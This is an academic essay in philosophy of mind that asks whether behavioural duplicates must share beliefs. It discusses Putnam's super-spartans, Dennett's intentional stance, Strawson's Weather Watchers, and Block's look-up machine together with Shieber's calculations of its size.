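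These considerations have some force, but none is decisive. People can learn a word from symptoms and still use it to refer to their cause. In Putnam's example, doctors first identified polio by its symptoms, and after the discovery of the virus they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. They hadn't changed the word's meaning, because "polio" had always meant something like "the disease normally responsible for these symptoms". "Belief" might likewise refer to whatever normally makes people bring in the washing, in which case a creature could show all the signs of a belief without having it.

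Putnam also argues that we could test for mental states that never show in behaviour. He imagines that scientists detect waves coming from human brains and find a simple code that turns them into coherent English, matching what people say they are thinking. If the same code worked on creatures who always denied being in pain, and their decoded waves were full of complaints about pain, this would be strong evidence that they were in pain. Similarly, lines in the spectrum of sunlight are good evidence that there is cadmium on the sun, even though nobody has heated cadmium there. The evidence from the waves could mislead, since scientists might later decode a second kind of wave in which the creatures gloated about having faked the first. But evidence for ordinary empirical hypotheses can mislead too, and the hypothesis that the creatures are in pain is one of these.

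So a behaviourist can't argue that a hidden difference between behavioural duplicates would be undetectable and therefore unreal. The behaviourist needs a separate argument that no difference the instruments found would be a difference in belief. The Martians show that many kinds of inner workings are compatible with intelligence. Block accepts this but thinks that at least one kind is incompatible with it.

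### Dispositions, stances and interpreters

According to Putnam, the behaviourism he attacks began in the 1930s, when philosophers in Vienna took mathematics as their model. Logicians had shown how to treat numbers as sets, and the Viennese hoped to treat mental events as constructions out of actual and possible behaviour. Any statement about the mind would then translate into one about behaviour. Nobody produced the translations, and by the 1960s many philosophers claimed only that some statements about behaviour follow from the meanings of mental words. Supervenience on behaviour doesn't require even that, since it isn't a claim about meaning.

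In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle treats belief as a disposition with many different manifestations. Someone who believes the ice is thin skates warily, warns others and agrees when they say it is thin. As Block explains, Ryle takes a glass's brittleness to be just the fact that it breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. Likewise, he did not think of a belief as an inner state that produces these actions. Ryle could therefore accept Kim's claim that behaviour fixes belief, but he would have rejected Kim's reason for caring about it, which was to show how beliefs cause behaviour.

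Ryle's list of what people tend to do when they believe the ice is thin also includes telling themselves that it is thin and picturing possible disasters, neither of which an observer can see. If such silent thoughts can manifest a belief, two people could match in all their outward behaviour and still differ in Ryle's dispositions. The Royal Institute of Philosophy notes in an article on behaviourism that Ryle usually refused to be called a behaviourist, and Owens (2014) argues in a doctoral thesis that he was not one.

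Michael Dummett makes a narrower claim, about knowledge of a language. In a 1976 essay that Block quotes, he considers a Martian who learns a human language and a robot that behaves in the ways essential to a speaker. He says we could attribute implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning for the language to either of them "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if their internal mechanisms were entirely different from ours. This does not require full behavioural duplication, because a robot could do everything essential to speaking Dutch without sharing any particular Dutch speaker's opinions. Dummett also leaves open whether two competent speakers who behave alike must agree about everything else.

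Daniel Dennett holds that anything is a believer if its behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail by taking what he calls the intentional stance towards it. To take this stance is to assume that the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. People take this stance towards a chess computer when they expect it to protect its queen, although they know nothing about its program.

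Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) is his best answer to the objection that this view seems to make beliefs exist only in the mind of the predictor. He considers a grid of black and white dots that forms a row of black squares, except that some of the dots are the wrong colour. One could describe the grid dot by dot, or more briefly as a row of squares with certain exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. He thinks beliefs and desires are real in roughly this way, as patterns in behaviour that let us predict a great deal from little information.

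Dennett's account seems to imply that behavioural duplicates have the same beliefs, because they show the same patterns. However, Block reports that Dennett accepts a behavioural account of intelligence only if the system searches for its responses in a certain way, which is a condition on its internal processes.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett is bothered by Dennett's willingness to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. A thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and this one mechanism explains everything we might explain by saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 68 degrees and does what it thinks will keep it there. By contrast, an animal may get food by digging, climbing or keeping very still, depending on what it sees, smells and hears. It is hard to believe that a single mechanism covers just these cases. "It does what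 it thinks will get it food" does cover them, and also supports predictions, such as that the animal will somehow go after a particular rabbit. Bennett concludes that explanations by belief and desire are fully legitimate only when they unify behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation unifies. A chameleon that catches flies by one simple link between eye and tongue fails this test, even if nobody has discovered the link.

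Whether Bennett's test is a condition on a creature's internal workings depends on how one reads it. He defines a mechanistic generalisation as one that connects a single kind of sensory input with a single kind of movement. If behavioural duplicates sense things in the same way, they share all such connections, so they pass or fail together. Elsewhere he talks about the number of mechanisms. On that reading, a machine that found all its responses by one simple search procedure might fail the test, even if its responses were as varied as a person's.

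Donald Davidson considers a harder case in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), which asks how someone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language. Suppose the interpreter can tell which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and notices that she accepts "Es regnet" just when it is raining nearby. The sentence probably means that it is raining, but it could mean that it is snowing if she always mistakes rain for snow. The interpreter can't discover what she means without knowing what she believes, or vice versa. Davidson's solution is to work out both together, assuming that she is mostly right and mostly consistent. He thought that an interpreter with all the relevant evidence could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes.

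Unlike Dennett, Davidson ties belief to language, so a dog or a wordless robot doesn't have beliefs in his sense. He also thinks an interpreter needs to know about the speaker's surroundings as well as her behaviour, for example that it is raining when she makes certain sounds. His view therefore implies at most that belief supervenes on behaviour and surroundings taken together.

### Dispositions to feel and to think

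In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2002) keeps Ryle's idea that to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions, but explicitly includes dispositions that don't show in behaviour. His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief typically has behavioural dispositions, such as to say so when asked and to go to the fridge for a beer. She also tends to feel surprised if the fridge turns out to be empty, which Schwitzgebel calls a phenomenal disposition because it is a disposition to have a conscious experience. She has cognitive dispositions too, such as a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house.

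He calls the cluster the dispositional stereotype for the belief. Having the belief means matching the stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects, and what counts as appropriate depends partly on context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. This fits well with Wimmer's argument, in *Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition* (2021), that a person can believe something without being disposed to rely on it in reasoning.

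Some failures to match don't count against a belief. Joe may keep quiet about his beer because he is stingy, or because his voice would set off a bomb, but there is no doubt about what he believes in either case. Other cases are unclear. If Joe knows his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer, Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no straightforward answer to whether he believes there is beer in his fridge.

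On Schwitzgebel's account, two behavioural duplicates can differ in belief. Suppose both open an empty fridge, raise their eyebrows and say "That's odd", but only one is disposed to feel surprise. They then differ in one of the dispositions that make up the belief that there is beer in the fridge. If this is the only difference, both probably match the stereotype for that belief well enough to count as believers. If one of them never feels anything, it fits the stereotype much less well, and the account doesn't settle whether it has the belief. It may be neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that it does. A strict behaviourist has to say that the creature has the belief, while anyone who thinks that all belief requires consciousness has to deny it.

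### Ice cream and axle grease

The best-known objection to behaviourism goes back to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach in the 1950s. Suppose a behaviourist says that wanting an ice cream cone is being disposed to grasp one when offered it. In Block's version, a woman who wants an ice cream won't take the cone if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease and the offer is a joke, or if she would rather go without than owe the giver a favour. The behaviourist can add that she must believe it is ice cream and have no stronger desire to refuse it. But then the definition of one desire mentions a belief and other desires, which makes it circular, as in the umbrella example.

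A disposition can be present without showing itself, but pointing this out doesn't help the behaviourist much. A fragile glass would still be fragile if a sorcerer stood ready to coat it with something protective the moment anyone struck it, and perhaps a frightened witness is still disposed to say what she believes. Schlosser (2020) argues in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that this reply deals with the counterexamples but misses their point. How beliefs combine with desires is part of what beliefs and desires are, so an account that leaves it out is incomplete.

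The objection shows that we can't define beliefs and desires one at a time in terms of behaviour, but not that behavioural duplicates could have different beliefs or desires. The woman who refuses the supposed axle grease isn't a behavioural duplicate of someone who dislikes ice cream, since one lick would change her mind. The objection also poses little problem for Dennett and Davidson, because they ascribe beliefs and desires together, as a set that makes sense of all the behaviour. They face a different problem if two such sets can fit the same behaviour equally well.

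Schlosser thinks behaviourists can even define belief and desire, if they borrow the Ramsey sentences that functionalists use. Most dispositions have a causal basis, such as the molecular structure that makes a glass fragile, and these bases can interfere with each other. For example, whatever makes a man jittery after too much coffee can also stop him from falling asleep when he is tired. A behaviourist could therefore define belief and desire together, as the bases of behavioural dispositions that interact in certain ways. But this makes belief depend on what is inside the creature. Unless either-or combinations of states count as causal bases, Schlosser's behaviourist has the same problem as Kim did with the two umbrella devices, and avoids circular definitions only by giving up the claim that behaviour alone settles belief.

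### Super-spartans and perfect pretenders

Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans", adults who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince or scream. If they mention pain, they do so in a pleasant, even voice. A behaviourist might reply that their children still cry, and that this entitles us to ascribe pain to the species. So Putnam supposes that, after millions of years, the children can talk from birth and already share their parents' ideals. Finally, he describes the X-world, whose inhabitants no longer even talk about pain and pretend not to know what the word means. An X-worlder may still think that he can't bear another minute and that a scream would disgrace his family. Putnam concludes that someone's being in pain entails nothing about their behaviour, not even what they will normally or probably do.

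Block adds the opposite case of people who feel no pain but have such an overwhelming desire to seem hurt that they always act as if they were. If both kinds of people are possible, the usual dispositions are neither necessary nor sufficient for pain.

These examples are about pain, which is not an intentional state on the definition used here, but they also involve beliefs. An X-worlder in agony knows he is in agony. Suppose his neighbour behaves exactly as he does but feels fine. One of them believes he is in pain and the other doesn't, so if they are behavioural duplicates, belief doesn't supervene on behaviour.

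Putnam's own story gives a reason to doubt that the X-worlder and his pain-free neighbour are behavioural duplicates. He describes a super-spartan who is converted to our way of life, starts to show pain, and reports that his earlier pains were just as bad. An argument is a stimulus like any other, and one that would get the X-worlder to confess would presumably have a different effect on a neighbour who has nothing to confess. They are duplicates only if no argument, bribe or act of kindness would ever make the X-worlder give himself away. Putnam doesn't need to assume this, because he is attacking claims about what mental words mean, but a counterexample to supervenience requires it. If we grant it, the behaviourist has to say that a man who knows he is in agony and a man who feels fine have the same beliefs about how they feel, which is very hard to accept. A more modest behaviourist could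 make an exception for beliefs about one's own sensations. Kim, who already makes an exception for qualia, may need this one too.

The pretenders are less useful against the claim that anything that behaves like a person has a mind. A man who feels no pain can pretend to be in pain, but Block doubts that anything unintelligent could perfectly pretend to be intelligent, in the sense of being able to think or reason at all. Pretending involves wanting to give an impression and having some idea of how to do it. A perfect pretender would therefore have beliefs and desires, though perhaps not the ones it seemed to have. A counterexample would have to behave like a person while having no mental states at all, so it could not be pretending. Block designed his look-up machine to meet that requirement.

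### Creatures that cannot act

A totally paralysed person has beliefs but behaves no differently from a stone, which already seemed to refute full supervenience. She is a slightly imperfect counterexample, because she remains an agent, as Milligan (2007) points out in *Whimsical Desires*. She may be disposed to try to move, and part of what is frustrating about paralysis is that trying achieves nothing.

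The Weather Watchers are a clearer example. In *Mental Reality*, Galen Strawson describes them as intelligent creatures who live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs and desires, but they have nothing to move with and aren't disposed to behave in any way. They haven't been injured, and they don't try to move.

Suppose two of Strawson's Weather Watchers are looking at the same bank of cloud. One believes it will bring rain by evening, and the other believes it will pass to the north. Neither would ever act, whatever happened, so they match in behaviour but differ in belief. If they are possible, intentional states don't supervene on behaviour. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that the story succeeds against the idea that wanting is a disposition to act. He doesn't think Strawson argues for his further claim that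 wanting is essentially connected with pleasant and unpleasant experience, but the counterexample doesn't depend on that claim. A functionalist could accept the counterexample by saying that the first Watcher's belief comes from the sight of dark clouds and will lead to disappointment if the evening is dry.

A behaviourist might answer that the Weather Watchers do have dispositions, because one that expects rain would head for shelter if it had legs. Strawson replies that the trigger for a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise, as Milligan says, a heap of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, since it would do so if someone first organised it into an opera lover. Even without this restriction, the answer doesn't help the behaviourist much. A Watcher given legs would head for shelter because it already believed that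 rain was coming, and this belief can't consist in anything it did or was disposed to do before it had legs.

Milligan tries to show that ordinary people, too, can have desires without dispositions to act. His example is a man whose friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H2O. Because the man cares about his friend, he wants Torter to be H2O, although there is nothing he could do about it. One might object that he would do something if he came to believe that he could. Milligan therefore also rules out, as triggers, changes in a person's beliefs about what is desirable or which actions would work. Without a rule like this, he says, we would have to say that Gandhi had a disposition to commit murder, since he would have tried to if he had come to think it desirable and believed that the moment was right.

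The second part of Milligan's restriction, about which actions would work, seems too strict for comparing behavioural duplicates. A thirsty hiker would turn left if someone told her there was a stream on the left, and the comparison is supposed to include facts like this. Similarly, if an experimenter persuaded the friend that pressing a button would make Torter turn out to be H2O, he would press it. Someone who didn't care whether Torter was H2O might not. So Milligan's example may show that a desire need not involve a disposition in his narrow sense, but it doesn't give us behavioural duplicates with different desires. The friend also differs from a Weather Watcher, who wouldn't act whatever lie it was told about a button.

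The Weather Watchers are therefore a counterexample to Kim's conclusion as he words it, but neither they nor the paralysed person is a counterexample to his premise, which is only about creatures that behave as we do.

A critic might try to close this gap by asking why an active person couldn't also have a belief that never affected her behaviour. But a Weather Watcher's beliefs are connected with its hopes and disappointments, and in an active person those would normally show sooner or later, if only in answer to a question. To keep the belief from ever showing, we would have to cut off a whole group of thoughts and feelings from the person's speech and movement, as if a Weather Watcher were living inside her skull. If two people behaved identically and only one had a Weather Watcher inside her, it would be natural to say that the extra beliefs belonged to the Weather Watcher and that the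 two people agreed about everything.

### Capacities instead of dispositions

Block thinks that behaviourists about intelligence can avoid the standard objections by talking about capacities instead of dispositions. His account of the difference is, roughly:

- Disposition: if the creature receives input i, it produces output o.
- Capacity: if the creature is in internal state s and receives input i, it produces output o.

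A woman who has taken curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles, isn't disposed to answer questions. She still has the capacity to answer them, because she would do so if she were in a different internal state, one in which her muscles worked. That state might also include being willing to talk. A behaviourist who wants to avoid mentioning mental states can describe the internal state in physiological or functional terms or, for a machine, say that its fuses are intact.

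Block then defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Paralysed people and brains in vats satisfy this definition because they have the capacity but lack the means to use it. Someone who perfectly feigns stupidity also has the capacity but chooses not to use it. The Chisholm-Geach objection doesn't apply either, because the many beliefs and desires that might keep a person from talking sense don't take away the ability to do so.

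It is harder to say that the Weather Watchers, whom Strawson invented after Block's paper, have the capacity to behave intelligently. Block doesn't want to say that a creature has every capacity it could have had. He notes that the actual Jimmy Carter can't bear children, even though surgeons give him a womb in some possible world. Giving a Weather Watcher a mouth or a hand seems more like this operation than like waiting for curare to wear off. If so, Weather Watchers think without the capacity to behave intelligently, and the capacity is not necessary for thought. A behaviourist could still insist that it is sufficient.

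Capacities also do little to distinguish one belief from another. Any English speaker has the capacity to say that the shop shuts at six, and to hurry to get there in time, whatever she thinks its hours are. Someone who believes that it shuts at six would do these things if she wanted to be truthful or needed milk, but adding those conditions brings back the Chisholm-Geach problem. The definition in terms of capacities is therefore at most an account of what it takes to think at all. Block presents it as the best a behaviourist can do, then argues that his look-up machine would satisfy it without having any thoughts.

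## The view that internal processing matters

Block thinks that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. If it is right, one of two behavioural duplicates could be fully intelligent while the other isn't intelligent at all. Something that isn't intelligent in Block's sense has no thoughts, and presumably no beliefs or desires either. Psychologism therefore threatens even the modest claim that every behavioural duplicate of an active human has some intentional states.

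### A machine that looks up its replies

Block argues against a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block thinks intelligence shouldn't be defined by such a test, because the result depends on the judge. A sharp judge might fail an intelligent machine after recognising its odd style, and a gullible judge might be fooled by a simple program. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about the father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

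Block therefore removes the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can say in non-mental terms which replies are sensible. This is a generous concession, because "sensible" is a mental notion, as he points out in a text for the online course *24.09x Minds and Machines*. Even "throwing" is partly one, he adds, since the same movements might be a dance to get ants off. With this concession, the behaviourist can still define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

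He then describes a machine that satisfies the definition. English has finitely many words, so there are finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. Some of them read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. A large team of programmers lists all of these, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one of these and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

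In a smaller version, the programmers choose only one reply to each remark the judge might make at each point. The conversations then form a tree that branches wherever the judge speaks, and the machine follows the branch that matches what the judge says.

Both machines can reply sensibly to anything, so both are intelligent by the definition. Block thinks such a machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and concludes that the definition is wrong. The machine is a more troublesome case than a two-way radio because the machine itself has the capacity to reply. A radio gives sensible replies only if somebody at the other end hears the questions, whereas the machine's programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything.

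In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber traces the idea to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. Block was the first to work it out at length.

### From conversation to a whole life

A machine that only types isn't a behavioural duplicate of a person. Block admits he hasn't shown that his machine could match a real individual even in conversation. But he suggests that the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. To match her timing, the table must also specify when to print each character. McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that she would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

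Extending the machine to seeing and moving looks harder, because light and pressure seem to vary continuously, and nobody can list infinitely many stimuli. Block replies by imagining Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. If these Martians were otherwise just like us, nobody would say that their eyes kept them from being intelligent. But a picture with n dots can take only 2ⁿ forms, so there are only 2ⁿᵏ possible sequences of k pictures. Any other sense that works in small steps also has a finite number of possible inputs in a given time. Programmers could in principle list every series of inputs such a creature might receive in that time and store a movement for each. Block believes that human senses could also work in steps fine enough to make no difference to our minds or behaviour.

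In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson describe a tree of possible inputs and responses for a man called Jones. The top row lists every combination of light, pressure and so on that could reach the surface of his body at the first moment of his life. The next row gives his response to each, the row after that lists everything that could happen next, and so on for 150 years. Jones's Blockhead twin is a body that looks like his, controlled by a chip containing this tree. It responds to everything as he would.

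The twin even matches Jones in what he would learn. On branches that include a year of French lessons, the later entries contain the French Jones would speak by then, including his mistakes. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, illustrates the mechanism with a computer that runs a huge set of spreadsheets. The computer finds the code for the body's current sensory state in the first column, sends out the movement listed in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. With only one sheet, the same stimulus would always produce the same movement, and the body could never seem to learn.

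### Whether the machine really lacks thoughts

Block rejects the objection that any machine's intelligence is really that of its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its later successes would be its own, just as ours don't belong to our parents. But if the look-up machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a response to that exact conversation.

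This can't be the whole explanation, because Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by cosmic accident, and then it would not be repeating anyone's thoughts. His underlying objection is that the machine's processing is too simple.

Another objection is that we normally judge intelligence by what a thing can do, so Block is only proposing a new meaning for the word. He replies with the example of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. When we find out, we stop thinking he is a genius, and we don't feel that we have changed the meaning of the word. So our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that performance can be misleading.

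The story supports Block's view less than it seems to. The copyist would lose badly if he played one grandmaster on his own, so his behavioural dispositions differ from a real genius's. A behaviourist can agree that one performance may mislead. Block needs the stronger claim that a complete set of dispositions may mislead, and only the example of the look-up machine supports that.

Block answers the charge of chauvinism more convincingly, since psychologism can exclude the machine without excluding his Martians. He thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may involve applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He wishes he could say more but doesn't think he has to, since we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better one.

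Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think that a believer's later thoughts must develop out of earlier ones. A state is the belief that if P then Q partly because, together with the belief that P, it tends to cause the belief that Q. In Blockhead, every entry that could govern Tuesday's behaviour was already on the chip on Monday. Monday's events affect which entry the machine uses on Tuesday, but not what that entry contains. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this with a recipe for roast duck that refers the cook to another recipe for the sauce but has no influence on what the sauce recipe says.

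This seems a good account of what is missing, though McDermott gives a reason for caution. Suppose cognitive science produces a program that models a human mind, and we would credit a computer running it with beliefs. Automatic rules for making programs faster could turn it into a look-up table with the same outputs. McDermott thinks we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original program, so we can't just assume that a look-up machine has none.

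However, a system can keep producing the same outputs while losing some of its inner states. The calculator that looks up its products could be an optimised version of the one that adds repeatedly, but it has no running total. McDermott's argument works better as a challenge to say where thought stops. A child who has memorised that seven eights are fifty-six no longer works it out, and nobody thinks she has become less of a thinker. If engineers replaced one piece of reasoning after another with stored results, it would be hard to say which replacement removed the last belief. But many real differences lack sharp boundaries, and this may be one of them.

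Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He thinks the example supports some version of behaviourism, and he follows Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. Although the machine's replies are supposed to be as sensible as anyone's, using language involves more than producing good sentences. A machine that only receives and sends text can't fetch a book or notice that one is missing, so one can reasonably doubt that it means anything by "book".

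Jones's twin escapes this criticism because it fetches books as reliably as Jones does. A defender of Ben-Yami's conclusion could say that the twin's words still aren't its own, just as a tongue-tied suitor's words aren't his own when a friend whispers them to him. But the suitor would fall silent if his friend left, so his dispositions show that the words aren't his. Nothing the twin would do shows this about its words, so to say they aren't its own we have to look at the chip or at where the chip came from, and a behaviourist can't do either.

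Pelczar accepts that Blockhead has beliefs and desires. He calls his view input-output functionalism, on which cognitive properties depend on how a brain's outputs vary with its inputs, regardless of the processing in between. Unlike behaviourism, this view requires the creature to have a brain, natural or artificial, with the right input-output profile. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson illustrate the difference with Jane, who behaves normally only because distant puppeteers control her. A behaviourist might say that she has a mind like ours, but an input-output functionalist would deny it.

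Pelczar argues first that beliefs are whatever is mainly responsible for the behaviour we take as evidence of belief, and that input-output features of the brain are mainly responsible for that behaviour. Pelczar's second argument is that natural selection favoured brains both for their cognitive abilities and for how they made bodies behave, and that their internal wiring mattered almost entirely through its effects on behaviour. Pelczar infers from this that cognitive abilities are input-output properties.

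The evolutionary argument is hasty. Natural selection favoured certain wing shapes because they produce lift, but a wing's shape isn't the lift it produces. Memory and planning might similarly be ways of producing useful behaviour. Pelczar recognises that opponents can reply to both arguments in this way, and asks them for a good reason to think that the inner workings are essential to cognition. Blockhead itself looks like such a reason to anyone who shares Block's reaction to it, but Block's paper offers little to persuade anyone who doesn't.

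### How large the machine would be, and whether it matters

The obvious practical objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block takes from the psychologist George Miller an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. There are then 10¹⁵ possibilities for the opening sentence, 10¹⁵ for the next, and so on, which gives

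(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible strings. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings wouldn't be sensible conversations, and the tree version saves a great deal because it branches only at the judge's remarks. If the judge contributes fifty of the hundred sentences, the tree has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ complete branches, which is still hopeless.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He takes the behaviourist to be explaining what intelligence is, and such an explanation has to hold in every possible case. If someone defined a widow as a woman under ten feet tall whose husband had died, the mere possibility of an eleven-foot widow would refute the definition, even though human beings never grow that tall.

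Block thinks the machine is also a counterexample to behaviourism if behaviourism is meant as a law of psychology. If matter were infinitely divisible, tiny creatures could store all the tapes in a space the size of a human head. This might break the laws of physics, but he sees no reason why it should break the laws of human psychology, since people with minds just like ours could live alongside the tiny creatures. A world with the same psychological laws as ours could therefore contain an unintelligent machine that converses perfectly.

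None of this counts against the weaker claim that, in the actual world, anything that can converse like a person can think. McDermott says that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot interpret Turing this way. Shieber defends a similar position. He concedes that Block's machine is conceptually possible, so passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that, given a very weak assumption about how much information matter can hold, a long enough test can rule out memorisation almost as surely as a proof could.

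Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out the limit. If people speak at β bits of information per second, the number of different things they could say in t seconds is about 2 to the power βt. A machine of radius r can store about αr³ bits, where α depends on how densely it stores them. If the machine needs at least one bit for each possibility, the longest conversation it can handle is

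t = log₂(αr³) / β.

Shieber sets β at about 16.7, from 200 words a minute and five bits a word. For α he generously allows one bit in every Planck volume, a cube whose sides measure about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. His calculations give these limits:

| Machine | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe | 36.6 seconds |
| As large as a universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| Small enough for a signal to travel from centre to edge and back during the test | 26.9 seconds |
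| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Making the machine larger hardly helps, because each extra second of conversation multiplies the storage it needs by about 100,000. In his later summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber says that such a short test would be "no Turing Test at all".

This calculation would fail if matter were infinitely divisible, but Shieber's limit on storage is already very generous. Some work in quantum gravity suggests that a region's storage capacity depends on its surface area, not its volume, in which case the longest conversation would last about 18 seconds. Block also points out that real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them might need just a small tree and some of Weizenbaum's tricks. Such a machine might fool many judges, but it wouldn't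 be a behavioural duplicate, because a judge who knew the tricks could expose it.

Another objection is that the machine can pass only tests of limited length, whereas a fair test might go on for any length of time. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. The critic might say that we could go on forever if we had unlimited memory and never got tired or died. But this reply appeals to memory, motivation and mechanisms for using language, which a behaviourist isn't supposed to need. Even an endless test might not help the critic, because the programmers could keep adding tape ahead of the conversation without ever hearing what the judge said.

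### Computing a person's particles

Another way to exclude the look-up machine is based on its size. Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources required. If each step multiplies them by ten, three more steps require a thousand times as much.

Block first replies that this proposal already grants psychologism, because it restricts how a system may produce its behaviour. He also thinks it is ambiguous. If intelligent systems must avoid exponential methods altogether, human beings may not qualify, since our brains might use methods that work only because our tasks are short. If they need only postpone the combinatorial explosion for long enough, some reduced version of the look-up machine may qualify. Shieber thinks the restriction is less arbitrary than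 Block suggests, because the machine seems stupid on account of its reliance on memorised replies, and a ban on exponential storage is a precise way to rule that out.

To show that the restriction wouldn't exclude every mindless machine, Block describes a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body. It calculates how those particles would move when light from a screen reaches your eyes, and makes a robot's fingers type what yours would have typed. It might be able to do this for years with the same equipment, because it only has to keep solving the same equations. Block believes that when you do philosophy, this machine is calculating the paths of particles rather than doing philosophy.

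Other versions calculate the states of your neurons or of your psychological mechanisms. Block replaces the computer in the psychological version with a tiny person who knows only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing your mind. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the tiny person works out that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer.

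These machines are much weaker counterexamples than the look-up machine, and Block calls them only "arguably" unintelligent. Their later states develop out of their earlier ones, and if a computer tracks all your psychological states and how they affect one another, it is hard to see what a functionalist would find missing. The tiny person's ignorance doesn't settle whether the robot understands.

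Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson make the same point about John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols he does not understand. They give the room a robot body and call the whole system Lin. Lin might believe that she is entering Kowloon, although the man doing the calculations is in Dallas and has never heard of Kowloon. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that his claim about such simulations goes too far.

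### A dilemma for Kim

Kim says both that intentional states supervene on behaviour and that job descriptions define them. The look-up machine makes it hard to hold both views. Suppose a belief's job includes its relations to other inner states, as when the belief that it is raining combines with a desire to stay dry. Jones's twin has a chip full of entries, one of which is active at any moment, and nothing in it seems to do such a job. The twin therefore lacks Jones's beliefs despite behaving exactly like him, so intentional states do not supervene on behaviour.

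If job descriptions instead cover only the whole creature's inputs and outputs, the twin fits every description that Jones fits, so it is no counterexample to supervenience. But this is behaviourism again, or at best Pelczar's view, and it leaves out the inner causes that led Kim to define beliefs by their jobs.

The either-or states that rescued the umbrella device with the dial might seem to help Kim here. The argument assumes that Jones's inner state at any time depends only on how he started and what has reached his senses since. Each entry on the twin's chip corresponds to one such history. R is the state of being at any one of the entries whose histories would leave Jones believing that it is raining. Each of Jones's other inner states has a corresponding either-or state, defined in the same way. Whenever a stimulus would move Jones from one state to another, it moves the twin between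 the corresponding either-or states and produces the same bodily movement. The twin's either-or states therefore follow Jones's machine table exactly, and if they count as states that do jobs, the twin believes whatever Jones believes.

This would save both of Kim's claims, but only by making the definition so weak that even a look-up machine satisfies it. Kim is generally reluctant to accept either-or properties, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's account suggests another reason to exclude these. Jones's belief about the rain helps to produce his later thoughts, whereas being in R doesn't produce the entries that the twin will use later.

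If Kim excludes these states, he can keep his functionalism. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson conclude that Blockhead refutes only input-output functionalism. They think common-sense functionalism survives because it defines mental states by the roles everyone knows they play, and everyone knows, at least implicitly, that beliefs develop out of earlier beliefs and experiences. But they give up the claim that behaviour alone fixes belief.

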